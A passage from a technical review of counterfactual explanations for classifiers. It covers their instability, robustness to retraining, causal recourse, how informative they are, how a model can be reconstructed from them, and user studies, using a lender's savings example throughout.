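At the lender with the savings scheme, the nearest contrastive instance is £15,000 for someone with £22,400 and £30,000 for someone with £22,600. Leofante and Potyka show that similar people can get such different instances with any number of features. If the lender refuses everyone inside a ball, two people on opposite sides of its centre can be arbitrarily similar, yet their nearest contrastive instances will be a full diameter apart. Both instances are correct answers, so better software can't remove the difference.

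Artelt and colleagues limit how far apart two similar people's nearest contrastive instances can be. If the people are at most ε apart and the first is at distance D from her nearest instance, then the two nearest instances are at most 2ε + 2D apart. This is because the first person's instance is at most ε + D from the second person. His own nearest instance can't be farther from him than that, so the two instances are at most twice that distance apart.

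For the two savers, ε is £200 and D is £7,400, so their answers can differ by at most £15,200. They actually differ by £15,000. Artelt and colleagues call this bound rather loose, but the difference in this example is close to it.

With a linear classifier and L2 distance, such jumps can't happen. The nearest instance is the point on the boundary directly opposite the person, so it moves along with her. Artelt and colleagues calculate that if we add random noise with a variance of 1 to each of d features, the squared distance between the old and new nearest instances averages d − 1. They call this a curse of dimensionality because the distance grows with the number of features. But the same noise moves the person by an average squared distance of d, so her explanation moves slightly less than she does.

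Their experiments fit this reading. Noise with a variance of 1 changes each feature by about 0.8 on average, which gives the third column below. The last two columns are the median L1 distances between the instances before and after the noise, for a linear model called softmax regression:

| Dataset | Features | Typical change in the person | Change in nearest instance | Change in plausible instance |
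|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.71 | 48.78 |

The nearest instances moved about as far as the inputs did. The plausible ones moved less, and on the wine data much less, presumably because the density constraint pulled different inputs towards the same region. Artelt and colleagues recommend plausible instances for this reason, and argue that it is fairer to give similar people similar explanations. Stability can't be the only aim, because a lender could make its explanations perfectly stable by showing every refused applicant the same typical customer.

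Leofante and Potyka suggest giving people more than one instance. If everyone receives all the instances whose distance is within ε of their own minimum, then any two people less than ε/2 apart will each receive the other's nearest instance. This is because the first person's nearest instance is at most ε/2 farther from the second person than from the first, and the two people's minimum distances also differ by at most ε/2. With ε set at £500, each saver would see both £15,000 and £30,000.

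Such a list can be infinite, so their algorithm approximates it. It takes the nearest real cases from the other class, drops those that lie in nearly the same direction as one already chosen, and moves the rest towards the person until they reach the boundary. They compared it with DiCE on small neural networks, with at most five instances per person. When the input changed slightly, their list changed less than DiCE's. On the diabetes data, the average L1 distance between the old and new lists was 0.21 for their method and 0.33 for DiCE. Their instances were also closer to the person, and finding them took 0.02 seconds, compared with 73 for DiCE.

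Retraining the classifier causes a different problem. The nearest instance is on the boundary, so it will be refused if the boundary moves any further from the applicant. If the lender's threshold rises from 5 to 5.1, the applicant who saved exactly £10,000 is refused again. If thresholds are as likely to rise as to fall, about half the people who make exactly the change described will be refused, however small the shift.

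Leofante and Potyka cite several studies in which contrastive instances from many methods no longer flipped the decision after slight changes to a network's weights. *A Geometric View* reports an experiment that varied only the random starting values of the final linear classifier. Accuracy hardly changed, but the flip rate, the share of inputs whose decision a small change could flip, varied substantially. The differences between whole networks were larger. Two networks whose accuracy on handwritten digits differed by 0.01 had flip rates 65 percentage points apart. An auditor who wants to know how easily a decision could have gone the other way would get very different answers from those two networks.

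### Changing a feature and taking an action

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that these explanations assume a change in features corresponds to some action in the world, which need not be true. The instance (3, 2) implies that £10,000 more income would be enough for the applicant. Suppose she can earn that much only by taking a job in another city, and moving costs her £4,000. Her features are then (3, 1.6), which sum to 4.6, and the lender refuses her.

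Side effects can also reduce the change she needs. If a quarter of any rise in her income ends up in her savings, a raise of £8,000 brings her to (2.8, 2.2), which is enough. The explanation overstated the raise she needed by £2,000 because it held her savings fixed.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera respond in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) by searching over actions instead of inputs:

minimise cost(a) over actions a, subject to f(x_a) = c

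Here x_a is the person's features after the action has had all its effects. Calculating x_a requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature in terms of its causes. In the example, savings equal a quarter of income plus a personal amount, which is 1.5 for this applicant. We keep her personal amount, set her income to 2.8 and recalculate her savings as 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2.

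This is the right problem to solve for someone who wants to change the outcome, but solving it requires causal equations that lenders seldom have. If the applicant spends the whole raise, she ends up at (2.8, 2) and is refused. Changing a feature by itself at least gives a correct statement about the classifier, and a person needs only that to check her file or contest the decision.

### How much one instance reveals about the classifier

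A correct statement can still carry little information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the classifier could be. They start with every function the classifier could be, given what we already know, and keep those that match its output for the query instance. From these, they keep only the functions for which the explanation would also be valid. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a less complex set of functions.

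They measure the complexity of a set of functions by its Rademacher complexity. We draw random points, label each +1 or −1 at random, and see how well the best function in the set matches the labels. The average match over many draws is high for a flexible set and low for a rigid one.

Suppose the applicant learns that the lender would accept (3, 2), but not that this is the nearest such input. Günther and colleagues call this a weak counterfactual. If the classifier could be any continuous function, then whatever labels we give the random points, some continuous function matches them all and also accepts (3, 2). The complexity stays the same, so the explanation is uninformative in their sense.

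A strong counterfactual is a nearest contrastive instance. If (3, 2) is one under L1, the lender refuses everyone at a distance of less than 1 from the applicant. No remaining function can match a random point in that region labelled "accept", so the complexity of the remaining functions falls, even if we knew nothing about the classifier beforehand. The paper uses L2-style balls, but the argument is the same. The proof that no instance is closer is therefore useful to the reader as well as to the solver, provided that she knows about it.

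Exact solvers for trees, forests and small networks guarantee strong counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues write that practical methods never do, which is true of gradient searches but not of these solvers. For larger models, knowing that the classifier is simple can make up for the missing guarantee. For example, if the applicant knows that it's a tree with at most four leaves, one accepted input limits how the tree can classify other inputs.

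The standard for "informative" is also low, because any reduction in complexity counts. If income and savings range from 0 to 10, the region that (3, 2) rules out covers 2 per cent of all possible applications. With ten features on the same scale and the same distance, the region would cover about 3 parts in 100 trillion.

### Rebuilding the classifier from many instances

A set of explanations can reveal far more about a classifier than a single explanation. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, use the fact that the line from a person to her nearest contrastive instance under L2 meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. This is because a ball grown around her until it touches the boundary has the same tangent as the boundary at that point. Each nearest instance therefore reveals a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there.

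For a linear classifier, the nearest contrastive instance under L2 distance is enough to work out the whole decision rule. If the applicant at (2, 2) is refused and receives the instance (2.5, 2.5), she knows that the boundary passes through that point at a right angle to the direction (1, 1), so it must be x1 + x2 = 5. The L1 answer (3, 2) wouldn't have told her this, because many different lines could put the nearest instance there.

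Curved boundaries take more queries to reconstruct. If the accepted inputs form a smooth convex region, the share of inputs the reconstruction misclassifies shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of instances and d the number of features. With two features, doubling the number of instances cuts the error to a quarter. With eleven features, halving the error takes 32 times as many instances.

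In practice an attacker can copy a classifier by training a neural network on its answers. Dissanayake and Dutta require only that the copy give each contrastive instance a score of at least about 0.5. Treating the instances as ordinary accepted cases is less accurate, because training tends to leave some space between a boundary and the cases on either side, which puts the copy's boundary in the wrong place. They tested both methods on four datasets, using 400 queries and giving explanations only to refused people. Their copy agreed with the original on 94 to 99 per cent of test cases, compared with 89 to 92 per cent when the instances were treated as ordinary accepted cases. When the attacker didn't know the original network's architecture, agreement with their method was still 94 to 97 per cent.

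Plausible instances may reveal almost as much about a classifier as the nearest ones do. On data about home-equity borrowers, a copy built from 200 queries agreed with the classifier 96 per cent of the time, whether the queries returned the nearest instance or the nearest real accepted case. Agreement fell to 82 per cent with instances from a generative model.

These results weaken the argument that contrastive explanations protect trade secrets. One applicant learns little about a complicated model, but a competitor with a few hundred applications can copy much of its behaviour. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could also pool their explanations to estimate their chances before applying, which is useful when each credit application lowers a person's credit score.

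### What people learn from them

Few researchers have tested these explanations on people. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7 per cent of papers proposing a method included any user evaluation. Studies have fairly consistently found that people say contrastive explanations are useful, but the evidence that people perform better with them is mixed.

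*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) directly compared nearest instances with plausible ones. Participants played a game of feeding a pack of aliens, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. Only some of the plants mattered, and one of them helped only in certain combinations with others. The game had twelve rounds, and after every second round participants saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the nearest such choice, and the other saw the nearest one in the model's training data.

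Kuhl and colleagues expected the training data to help people learn what a good diet looks like. They recruited 100 people and analysed 74 after checks for inattention, 40 in the nearest group and 34 in the plausible group. The nearest group did better in the last two rounds, when its packs were significantly larger, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The average difference over the whole game was not significant.

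The two groups were equally good at naming the plants that mattered, and found the feedback equally helpful. The nearest group seems to have learned how to play without being able to say why it worked. One possible reason is that a small correction to one's own choice is easier to take in than a larger one. Also, participants couldn't recognise a plausible diet, because nobody knows what aliens usually eat. The result may therefore not carry over to a loan applicant, who knows something about incomes and savings.

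Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model's prediction. Each person received no explanation, an importance score for each feature, a single contrastive instance, or a contrastive instance given as a range of values for each feature. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation. The difference from no explanation was close to significant for the single instance (p = 0.079) but not for the importance scores (p = 0.163).

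Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their study doesn't show that ranges beat single instances, though they call the ranges clearly superior. Nor did any explanation help people predict the model's output for a new house, which is the more direct test of whether they understood the model. In a final task, people could leave the answer to the model. Those who had seen ranges did so more often than those who had seen no explanation, but only when they had all the information about the house.

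Ranges may suit people better. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images (2022)* describes a method for collecting the contrastive instances that people produce when a classifier mislabels a drawing or a digit. According to Röber and colleagues, these were broader and more typical of the target class than those that algorithms produce. Without minimising, REASONX gives ranges of this kind, such as "any savings of £30,000 or more".

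Distance is also a poor predictor of how people rate explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people rated 85 contrastive instances about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the prediction seemed accurate. The paper compares these ratings with seven standard measures, including L1 distance and the number of changed features. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining the measures didn't reliably help.

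The study had only 25 to 30 instances per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations. All the instances also came from one method, which steers towards typical members of the target class, so people never rated the actual nearest instances. Models fitted to each person do better. Choudhury and colleagues' final model predicted people's choices correctly 84 per cent of the time.
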